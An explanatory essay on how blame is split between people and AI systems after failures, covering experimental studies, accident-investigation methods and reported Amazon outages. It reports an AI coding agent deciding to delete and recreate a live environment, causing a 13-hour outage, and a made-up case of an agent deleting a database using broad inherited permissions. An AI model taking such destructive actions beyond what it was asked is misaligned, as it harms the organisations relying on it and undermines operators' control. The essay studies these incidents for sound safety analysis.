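Avery argues that people assign blame by looking for someone who can be morally at fault. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. But the experiment did not vary moral capacity separately from being human, so some other difference between people and machines could explain this correlation.

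In a final experiment, 80 people judged the AI version of the bail case, and half first read about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. Those who read about the research gave an average rating of 49.4, almost an even split of blame, compared with 38.3 for the others. The text stated clearly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer they thought was expected. Answers in this group also varied more, and Avery suggests that the information may have led a few people to blame the judge even more.

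People sometimes blame an operator for a crash even when they know the operator could hardly have prevented it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave each of 250 people one of five versions of a crash in which the car suddenly asked the driver to take over. The driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a 100-point scale. They rated the vehicle's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's. Whether the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or had let their mind wander made no reliable difference.

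Participants may have thought that the driver had failed at the one job left, staying alert. Avery's text offered another explanation, that the design of the handoff causes people to fail. This may explain the difference between the two results, but that is a guess, because the studies used different cases. If it does, an investigator who wants to be fair to the engineer at the database company has to report that the engineer didn't read the forty-one changes and also explain why nobody could have read them in the time.

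### When both of them make a mistake

The engineer failed to stop the agent but did not take over from it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar arrangement with stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary. Either could be a human or a machine.

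In some of the first experiment's stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. The 786 participants blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. Making the mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points out of 100, while being human raised it by only about 2. In other stories, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Human drivers then received blame ratings about 17 points higher than machines did.

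The gap arose because people were more lenient towards a machine that shared control with a human. The ratings for the machine side combine blame with causal responsibility, and the car with the company that made it. The average rating was 68 when machines filled both roles, 57 when the machine steered with a human as backup, and 53 when the human steered with the machine as backup, although the machine's behaviour was the same. In a second experiment, with 382 people, the rating was 76 for a fully automated car, and 60 and 49 for the two kinds of shared control.

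Human drivers received higher ratings in all five experiments in which both drivers erred, but the gap varied widely, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The gap was about 17 points in the first two experiments and under 4 in a third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. It was 11 points and less than 3 in the last two, and the smallest gap came from the largest sample, of 2,000 people.

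*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release on this work from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the reason for the leniency as an open question. It suggests that the public does not yet see an AI-controlled car as an independent agent that can decide freely. If so, the results may not hold for systems that people do see that way.

### AI agents that choose their own methods

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about a more recent kind of system. In their stories, an AI and a human user are involved in hacking bank accounts, and the researchers varied who chose to do it. Participants in the UK and US, between 52 and 82 for each version, rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100:

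| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

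Across the first three rows, ratings changed most when the AI, instead of the user, chose the illegal method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. But people rated humans and AIs differently in the same role. An AI that carried out an order to hack received 47, while a human who carried out the same order received 87.

Participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, their estimates for the user and the AI did not differ reliably, but their blame ratings for the two were 39 points apart. They saw both as necessary to the theft but did not consider them equally at fault.

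A further experiment with 160 people added the AI's developer to the story. In one version the developer released the system although its own tests had shown that it could attack banks, and in the other it skipped the tests. People judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. They assigned less causal responsibility to the user when the developer was included, but their judgements of the AI were largely unchanged.

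Another 160 people read a version that divided the AI into a language model, which planned the theft, and a separate tool, which carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, they blamed the tool (79) more than the model (70). They gave the user an average rating of 28, compared with 50 in the version with a single AI, although the user had done the same thing in both. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, so differences between the samples may explain some of this drop.

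All of these stories involve an obvious crime and make clear what each party decided, but an agent's log may not show whether the engineer's instructions implied a deletion or the agent misread them.

People also blame language models for less dramatic failures. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered how chatbots can manipulate their users. In a scenario about a model with opaque reasoning, 13 participants held the model itself responsible, 11 the company and two the user.

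### Why the experiments disagree

Control over the harmful choice best explains these results. Awad's participants blamed the driver who swerved, and Carro and Lagnado's blamed whoever decided to hack. In Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* (2025), 628 people across three studies judged cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. They blamed whichever had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines.

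*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2025) found that blame can also shift to people further removed from the harm. The study compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm caused by automated cars and robot soldiers. The less the human was involved, the more participants blamed the manufacturer and its executives. This held whether they rated each party separately or divided a fixed total of blame among them.

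Humans seem to receive extra blame mainly when they share a single task with a machine and both fail. The human's duty to supervise may explain part of this, but not all of it, because Awad's participants also blamed the human more when the machine was the backup.

Acting last affects blame less than one might expect. In the five experiments where both drivers erred, being the secondary driver changed ratings by between −7 and +2 points. A user who ordered an AI to hack received more blame than the AI, even though the AI acted last. Order may matter more between two parties of the same kind, such as the language model and its tool.

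How independent a system appears also affects how people judge it. In *Hazardous machinery*, which reports three experiments, people put more blame on machines involved in accidents when they were described as "autonomous robots" instead of "machines". They blamed the humans responsible for safety about the same amount either way. An organisation that calls its software an autonomous agent may therefore increase the blame on the software without reducing the blame on its staff. But in Meier and colleagues' third study, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other, so whether staff are blamed less probably depends on the case.

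According to *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people also judge road accidents by what they believe machines and humans can do, and those beliefs may be wrong. In one scenario the usual difference reversed, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how easily the human driver could have foreseen the incident. A survey on surgical robots, *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), found that respondents held the manufacturer most responsible for technical faults and the surgeon most responsible when the surgeon was in control. When the robot acted autonomously, no answer had a majority, but the most common was still the surgeon, who had only a limited role in the decisions.

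Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in what participants were asked. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues) found that 2,647 people blamed automated cars more than human drivers when the story gave no details of the accident. This result and Awad's can both be true, because this study compared a machine in one accident with a human in another, while Awad's participants compared a human and a machine that had both failed in the same accident.

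*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) suggests that the comparison matters because people who see harm look for someone to blame, and may seize on the only candidate a researcher offers. Avery's main scale had the opposite limitation, since any fault that participants moved away from the AI had to go to the driver. If the same holds for incident reviews, a form that offers only "operator error" and "AI malfunction" will tend to produce one of those answers, and neither covers the managers who granted the deletion rights.

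### Who answers for real incidents

Participants in an experiment get a complete story and have nothing at stake, whereas after a real incident the facts come out slowly and the companies involved can influence how the public hears them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the aftermath of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, using 4,743 related reports.

A study of 962 incidents in a database of AI failures found no sign that companies respond more often when their involvement is publicly known. The developer and deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) were both known in 71.5% of incidents, but the database's editors had tagged only 48 incidents, or 5%, as having a response. Incidents in which a single organisation was both developer and deployer made up about 45% of the total but only 33% of those with responses, which implies a response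 rate of about 4%. Incidents in which neither was known made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses, which implies a rate of about 15%.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the editors used the tag loosely. It was meant for official statements by a developer or deployer, but only five of the 163 reports that carried it fitted that definition. Most incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the "responses" to them came from victims, parents, police and legislators. The editors also began tagging only in 2023, which may favour newer kinds of incident. The figures therefore show that the public can react strongly when it has nobody to hold to account, but not that being identifiable makes a company less likely to respond.

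Many of the responses were remarks to journalists or regulators in which companies pointed to somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher's spokesperson said that another firm had supplied the articles and had assured the publisher that humans wrote them. When a model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it. In official statements, companies said they intended to learn, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the companies had learned or would do differently.

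Organisations seem to respond more strongly to AI failures when somebody can put pressure on them. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on its first day on Twitter, the company published a blog post. After a later incident that harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Richards and colleagues treat the difference in responses to individual and organisational victims as tentative, which is right given so few cases.

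Richards and colleagues' material also contains an exception to the moral crumple zone. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes in which the company was both developer and deployer. When cars on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed Tesla instead of the driver. One noted that the crash was the third of its kind. A series of similar crashes with different drivers is harder to explain by each driver's carelessness, which may be why these journalists blamed Tesla, but the study did not test this explanation.

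The database can't show how often any of this happens. It depends on press reports, nearly all in English, and journalists prefer incidents that are surprising or controversial. A few people, several of them editors of the database, submitted hundreds of reports each. One said they stopped looking for more about an incident when new articles added nothing or when they ran out of time. When the database records no response from a company, the company may have ignored the incident, or it may have compensated the victims and repaired the system without telling the press.

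### Who gains from each answer

An operator who risks dismissal or prosecution is better off if the machine was at fault. A developer is better off if the customer configured the product badly or the user ignored a warning. The deployer can protect its choice of system and its staffing from criticism by blaming the operator, or shift responsibility for its own decisions to the supplier by blaming the software.

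In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) give examples of deployers attributing outcomes to algorithms and to people. They warn that a hospital may say that "the algorithm made the decision" and so hide the human choices behind the algorithm's design and use. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, alleging that an algorithm had denied care that doctors had approved. The company, by contrast, denied wrongdoing and said that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers had made every coverage decision. After a news report linked outages to an AI coding tool, Amazon similarly attributed them to "user error".

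These statements benefit the companies that made them, but they may still be true. The sepsis model's customers may have been able to adjust it, and the UnitedHealth case was still in court when Killoran and Park wrote. None of the studies observed how a company decided what to say, so the companies' motives are inferred from who benefits.

Avery's participants put most of the fault on the driver, even though they had nothing to gain from protecting a car company. A company that blames its operator may only be encouraging a conclusion that many people would reach by themselves. Avery expects this tendency to give technology companies an advantage in the first such cases to reach the courts.

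Companies can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Beckers and colleagues note that makers of partially automated cars require drivers, in their terms of use, to be ready to take over at any time, although research shows that people are bad at staying alert while a machine drives. Chatbot companies warn that their systems can make mistakes, and some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* saw these warnings as an attempt to deflect blame.

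## Where investigations stop looking for causes

An investigator may find that colleagues have already decided who was at fault for the deletion. If they blame the engineer, the first interviews will probably be about why nobody read the forty-one changes. If they blame the agent, the first request will be for its logs. Either view may be partly right, but it can leave the investigator with two or three causes, all close to the deletion, and a remedy that changes little.

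### Three ways to picture an accident

Investigators also rely on an accident model, which is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. According to an article from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, these models provide the reasoning behind investigation methods but are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised".

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, found that eight investigation manuals all relied on complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect lead to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model they started with, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix. They studied only the manuals, so they can't show how closely investigators follow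 the manuals in practice.

The simplest accident model is a single chain in which each event triggers the next, like a row of dominoes. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) attributes much of health care's interest in "root causes" to Heinrich, who in 1931 described industrial accidents as chains set off by a mechanical or, more often, a human fault. Reason's Swiss cheese model adds layers of defence, so an investigator lists the safeguards that should have prevented the harm and asks how each developed a hole.

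In 2004, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Managers, operators and software are all "controllers" that give instructions, receive feedback, and act on a picture of the situation that may be wrong or out of date. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. A controller may have given an unsafe instruction, failed to give a necessary one, or given one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.

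Leveson's investigation method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), applies this model to an accident. Investigators define the loss and the safety limits that should have prevented it. They then draw the controllers, from the operator up to managers and sometimes regulators, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them. They ask what each controller was responsible for, did and knew, and why its actions made sense at the time. They also look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments, before they recommend changes.

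Suppose that the engineer assumed the agent's permissions ruled out anything serious, while the administrator who set those permissions assumed that the engineer read every change. Managers received a weekly report showing that the engineer had approved all changes on time. Each of them relied on a safeguard that someone else was not providing, and the report gave no sign of trouble. The three models would draw attention to different parts of this situation:

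| Accident model | What the investigator asks | What this brings out | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | Which event led to the next, and where could someone have broken the chain? | The agent's command and the engineer's approval | The permission, which had been in place for months |
| Layered defences | Which safeguards should have stopped the deletion, and why did each have a hole? | The broad permission and the overloaded approval step | The way each safeguard led people to neglect the other |
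| Control structure | Who was responsible for keeping the data safe, and what did they know? | The two false assumptions and the misleading weekly report | A simple fault that needed no analysis of the whole company |

In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) quote Lundberg and colleagues to distinguish how causes combine from which kinds of cause an investigator considers. An investigator using a linear chain of causes can trace a failure back to a budget meeting, while one using a diagram of controllers can still stop at the engineer. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 shows why the range of causes considered matters. In *Why do work systems fail*, Read notes that the car's sensors had identified the pedestrian, but its safety systems had been disabled and a human operator was there to monitor the car. An investigator who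 considered only the operator's attention would have no reason to ask who had disabled the safety systems.

### Stop rules

Cedergren and Petersen cite three practical stop rules that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1990. Investigators stop when they lack the information to go further, when they find something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they have a cure.

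The inquiry into the deletion could end early for any of these reasons. If another firm trained the agent's model and won't disclose how, the investigator has no information to follow. The engineer's approval may seem to need no further explanation, because most people have seen a busy colleague approve something unread. And blocking the command is a fix the company can apply the same day.

For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. They found that many analyses stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes that had a practical remedy at the time. Ben Hutchinson's summary of the study lists other rules investigators gave for when to stop, such as going three steps back from the event or finding about five things to fix.

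Counting steps is inexact because the result depends on how finely the investigator divides events. Three steps back from the deletion might reach the staffing decision behind the forty-one approvals, or only the moment when the engineer opened the approval screen.

The interviewed investigators also described limits they had not chosen. According to Hutchinson, they ran short of time, had trouble reaching people at other companies, and met managers who were unhappy about criticism. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that most of the obstacles were more like the organisational factors that contribute to accidents than like flaws in investigators' thinking. If so, training investigators to resist bias would leave most of the obstacles in place.

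Stopping at a cause that the organisation can fix is often sensible, especially when the investigator has a week and a small budget. But if every investigation ends at something easy to fix, the totals across the organisation's reports will show which causes are easy to fix, and managers may mistake those causes for the main causes of accidents.

Investigators' backgrounds also affect what they find. Cedergren and Petersen analysed all 35 railway accident reports that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009, excluding those on trams, subways and special themes. The causes in the reports mostly concerned equipment, physical processes and the actions of staff. Company management, regulators and government received much less attention. Interviews with two investigators from each board suggested that they tended to focus on their own areas of expertise. A company that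 has only its machine-learning engineers investigate an AI incident may therefore learn a lot about the model but little about staffing.

*The context and habits of accident investigation practices* reports a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, who differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. They worked in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, so some of the variation may reflect differences between the accidents they deal with.

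Investigators can differ even when they use the same method. Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway (2012), in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators*, studied the differences that can arise when investigators independently apply one technique to find the causes of an accident. An early suspicion of the engineer could therefore still influence an investigator who follows the company's method correctly.

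Investigators may not look for a wider range of causes even when they have more time. In October 2010, a patient at a Swedish university hospital was recovering from heart-valve surgery when intensive care ran short of beds. Doctors moved the patient to a cardiology unit, whose staff provided care while the surgical unit kept formal medical responsibility. That night a nurse found the patient lifeless.

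The hospital investigated the death for four months and wrote a 14-page report. The health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18 pages, and Sweden's accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. Wrigstad and colleagues found that all three attributed the death to departures from normal practice that happened close to it in time and place. This is only one case, and the researchers had their own view of which wider causes a good report should include. But the case counts against the idea that investigators stop early only because they are rushed.

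Holloway and Johnson found contrary evidence in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, which analysed major investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US federal accident investigator. They concluded that the results refuted the common criticism that such investigations look for someone to blame and neglect organisational factors. The board's major cases may be a poor guide to how companies investigate themselves. But independence alone can't explain the board's better record, because the Scandinavian boards were independent too.

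### How a report steers its readers

Many people who decide what to change after an accident know about it mainly from a report. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Accident Report Interpretation*, tested whether the way a report is written affects the changes readers propose. They used a real near miss on a construction project in London. Two fitters were sealing a door high on a scaffold when one knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. The tool fell 16 metres through a gap and landed about three metres from another crew.

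The researchers recruited 93 staff from three construction companies, including engineers, managers and safety advisers, and randomly gave each one of three versions of a report. Each version went to 31 people, and the researchers asked each person to suggest three preventive or corrective actions.

The first version was the project's own report with the identifying details removed. It described the incident as a sequence of events and focused on what the fitters had failed to do. They had brought tool lanyards but not attached one, and had listed protective mats in their risk assessment but not used any.

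For the second version, Heraghty wrote a one-paragraph summary followed by an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. It covered the morning briefing, the personnel, the equipment, the work environment and the task.

The third version, also by Heraghty, gave five people's accounts in their own words, even where the accounts conflicted. Readers learned that a generator had drowned out the briefing and that the site's mats could not be fastened to anything. The fitters had asked for a more suitable tool, but the project was losing money and had stopped buying equipment. The scaffold had no nets because its builders had been moved to another job to meet a deadline worth £20 million. The fitter who forgot the lanyard was working his nineteenth day in a row, in 12-hour shifts.

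Readers of the three versions proposed 298 actions in total. These were the main kinds:

| Proposed action | Sequence of events | System analysis | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the people involved, including punishment | 27 | 8 | 5 |
| Punishment only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Practices directly involved, such as securing tools | 25 | 26 | 15 |
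| Wider practices, such as briefings and coordination | 32 | 28 | 50 |

Actions aimed at people made up 27.6% of the proposals from readers of the first version, compared with 8% for the second and 5.2% for the third. One reader of the first version recommended the "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". More than half of that version's 27 actions aimed at people only described what the workers should have done, such as using the lanyards, not how to make this happen next time.

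The two broader reports also led readers to propose different changes. Readers of the system analysis suggested the most changes to the workplace, while readers of the five accounts were much more likely to suggest changes to wider practices. The kind of report an organisation needs may therefore depend on whether it wants workplace changes, such as netting on the scaffold, or wants to reconsider wider practices, such as its deadlines.

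The experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of facts, because the second and third versions included information that the first left out. Heraghty and colleagues reply that a report's form helps determine its content, since an author who wants one coherent story tends to drop background and conflicting details. That fairly describes how reports are written, but a sequential report could still have included the £20 million deadline.

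The statistical test also treated the proposals as independent, although each reader supplied about three. Even in the worst case, where each reader's proposals count as only one, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The result for punishment is weaker, because as few as two readers could have proposed all four punitive actions. Most proposals concerned the system whichever version people read, including about 72% of those from readers of the first version.

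### From causes to remedies

Even when investigators set out to improve the system, they often recommend that people do better. In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) reviewed 11 studies of hospitals' internal investigations and sorted 4,579 recommendations using the action hierarchy. On this scale, a remedy is strong if it changes equipment, buildings or processes so that safety depends less on people. Reminders, training and warnings are weak.

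Training was the most common recommendation, at 27% of the total, and new procedures, memos or policies made up another 15%. A further 14%, such as "provide counseling", were too vague to classify. Only 223 were strong, which is 4.9% of all recommendations, or 6.8% of those that fitted the hierarchy. One Brazilian hospital supplied 29% of the recommendations, so these figures do not describe a typical hospital.

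The hierarchy ranks remedies by how well people expect them to work, and Lea found little evidence from health care that the ranking is right. The hierarchy is still useful for questioning some popular responses to AI incidents. Double-checking ranks as weak, so adding a second engineer to approve the agent's changes would give the database company another weak remedy. Withdrawing the agent's deletion rights would rank much higher.

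Few of the hospital studies report whether the recommendations worked. In one, local managers said 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals. In another, similar incidents kept happening despite repeated investigations.

The survey on outcome bias described earlier, also from Lea's thesis, provides a clue about why hospitals produce so few strong recommendations. Besides the two punitive remedies, participants could choose from two weak, two medium and two strong ones. Of their 2,452 choices, 29% were strong and 28% were weak. In the hospitals' own investigations, weak recommendations outnumbered strong ones by more than nine to one.

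People may therefore be willing to choose strong remedies when somebody has already suggested them. If an investigation stops at the engineer's approval, nobody has a reason to propose changing the agent's permissions. But the survey's participants did not have to pay for the remedies they chose or carry them out. Hospital investigators may avoid strong remedies because they are expensive or need another department's consent. The survey can't show which explanation matters more.

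Expertise seemed to help people choose remedies. On a scale from −1 (punitive) to 3 (strong), patient safety experts scored about a third of a point higher than members of the public. People who had been harmed in an incident, or whose close relative had been, rated staff about half a point more responsible on a five-point scale than others did. An organisation may still have good reasons to involve them, but their initial view of fault is likely to differ.

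Sometimes an organisation has chosen the remedy before the incident happens. Lea cites research suggesting that hospitals use incidents to support improvements they were already working on, and Hutchinson reports a similar pattern in the Swedish interviews. A manager who has wanted to buy monitoring software for a year may see the deletion as a reason to buy it. The software may be worth having, but buying it doesn't show that anyone has explained the deletion.

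### Objections to systemic methods

Methods such as CAST are meant to prevent this narrowing. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP and CAST among the approaches that researchers in human factors and safety science use widely. Safety professionals seem to use them much less. In *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety experts from ten countries and found that most of the practitioners among them did not know of STAMP or two similar methods.

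One objection is that these methods take too long. About a quarter of those interviewed, including four of the nine full-time accident investigators, mentioned the time an analysis requires. Supporters can reply that an organisation doesn't need to analyse every incident this way. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to prioritise which incidents, including near misses, to investigate. An organisation could then examine fewer events more thoroughly, although outcome bias may lead it to choose the most harmful ones instead of those it could learn most from. Narrower investigations can also be slow, since the one into the Swedish hospital death took almost three years and covered little beyond the event itself.

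Critics also worry that systemic methods set no limit on how widely they assign causes. If a report finds that everyone from the engineer to the government contributed, it may leave nobody with a clear duty to change anything. Of the experts interviewed, 45% mentioned that the need for accountability influences how people analyse accidents.

A linear chain of causes has no natural end either. With CAST, investigators can at least restrict the inquiry to people and organisations that had a responsibility for the safety limit that failed. After the deletion, this would include the administrator who set the permissions, the managers who set the engineer's workload and possibly the agent's supplier. Investigators would still have to decide whether to include the regulator. Listing thirty causes without recording who was responsible for each would be a poor use of the method, since recording those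 responsibilities could make accountability more specific.

The objection that nobody has shown these methods prevent accidents better is harder to answer. In the interviews, 38% of participants raised the need for empirical validation. Underwood and Waterson cite studies in which systemic methods gave a deeper explanation than older techniques or added to the findings of official reports, but a deeper explanation does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Benner (2003) noted that earlier comparisons of investigation methods had used inconsistent criteria, so they could not settle which methods were better. A fair test would follow organisations after they acted on their findings, but none of the hospital studies in Lea's review fully reported how often the same incidents happened again.

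## What the finding of "user error" leaves out

The deletion at the database company is a made-up example, but Amazon has had a very similar incident. In mid-December 2025, an outage in mainland China hit Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engineers had reportedly let an AI coding agent make changes to the system. Amazon blamed user error, then tightened its rules on access to live systems.

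### The December outage

Most of what is publicly known about the agent's part comes from the *Financial Times*, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

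Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault lay in a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the outage extremely limited and said no customers had asked about it. It also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

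Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, but called the tool's involvement a coincidence. Its public statement does not mention a deletion. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it. Outsiders therefore can't check either account.

The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon's statement called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which readers could take to mean that no second outage had happened. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

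### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. According to internal documents described by NDTV, one on 2 March, in which customers saw wrong delivery times, led to about 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million.

A briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The *Financial Times* saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

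Amazon answered that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It admitted that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

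| Outages | Reported by the press | Admitted by Amazon | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment; the outage lasted 13 hours; nobody else had to approve the change | An AI tool was involved; the engineer had broader permissions than expected | Whether AI was a cause; whether AI tools were involved in a second AWS outage |
| March 2026 | A draft note cited AI-assisted changes; somebody deleted the reference | One incident involved inaccurate advice from an AI tool; Amazon's systems let an error spread too far | Whether AI was a cause; whether Amazon introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted work |

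The draft note and Amazon's reply could both be accurate. The note described a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's reply covered outages from a single week. An engineer can also make an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code, by acting on an AI tool's advice. Even if Amazon's reply is accurate, it doesn't show how often AI had contributed to incidents since the previous summer.

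Nobody has explained publicly why the reference disappeared. An editor may have removed it because the evidence didn't support it, or because it would have been embarrassing. Amazon did not mention the edit in its published reply.

### How well the label fits

Amazon has good grounds for blaming access controls in the December case. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had not allowed it. People can also do serious damage with ordinary commands. Fortune (2017) reported that an outage of Amazon's storage service began when an authorised employee, following an established playbook, ran a command meant to remove a few servers and removed many more.

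Automation without AI can do the same. In October 2025, a clean-up process deleted a plan that AWS was using to direct traffic to one of its database services, and systems that needed the service could no longer connect to it. AWS published an account of how automated processes interacted to cause the failure. Unsurprisingly, it published more about this outage than about the December one, which was much smaller, but the account shows that the company can explain a failure without reducing it to a user's mistake.

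Amazon's argument shows that a fault like this could cause an outage with any tool, but AI could still have been necessary for this particular outage. The role was a latent condition, which did no harm until something used it. On the reported account, the outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, so its choice was also a cause.

Amazon has not said who configured the role, so it isn't clear who the "user" was. If an administrator had set it up months earlier, the engineer who ran Kiro may not have known how much it allowed. Amazon also hasn't said whether the engineer approved the deletion when prompted or had turned off approval requests. An engineer who approved the deletion despite a clear warning made a different mistake from one who never saw a warning, and the two cases need different remedies.

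The label fits the March incident less well. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" but also reported that an engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice. If the engineer would not have made the change without that advice, the advice was a cause. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the outdated wiki that the tool drew on, but might also have noticed the page's age, which the tool's confident answer may have hidden.

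### Permissions made for people

An investigation can easily stop at a misconfigured role, because the fault is familiar and the fix is obvious. Correcting the role would not change the practice of giving agents all of their operators' permissions. An engineer with a correctly configured role may still need to delete environments occasionally, and any agent the engineer runs would be able to delete them too.

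The same permission can be riskier when an agent has it than when an engineer does. LeadDev argues that the danger comes from permissions and speed, because an autonomous system doesn't hesitate or ask whether a change feels right. A company may have relied for years on its engineers' reluctance to delete anything important, without writing this down as a safeguard. When it gives an agent the same permissions, it may lose that safeguard without anyone deciding to remove it.

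An investigator would therefore want to know who decided that agents should share their operators' permissions, and whether anyone considered giving them fewer. Perhaps nobody decided it, and the agent ran under the engineer's account because that was the easiest way to set it up. Either answer would be more useful than "user error", because it would apply to every agent in the company.

### Whether agents make more destructive mistakes

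Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Whether this is reassuring depends on how hard it looked, and comparing the number of incidents is not enough. Suppose that a company's staff make a million changes to live systems in a year and its agents make 100,000, and that each group causes ten wrongful deletions:

Staff: 10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000 changes

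Agents: 10 / 100,000 = 1 in 10,000 changes

A list of incidents would show ten for engineers and ten for agents, although the agents' rate is ten times as high. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in the work. If engineers give agents only routine tasks, agents could be more prone to mistakes even when the two rates are equal. A higher rate for agents could also exaggerate how prone they are to mistakes if they are given the messiest repairs.

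A short record without accidents is little evidence that an agent is safe. If each change has an independent probability p of causing a wrongful deletion, the chance of none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 changes without a wrongful deletion, a company can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 100,000 changes a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 100 wrongful deletions a year.

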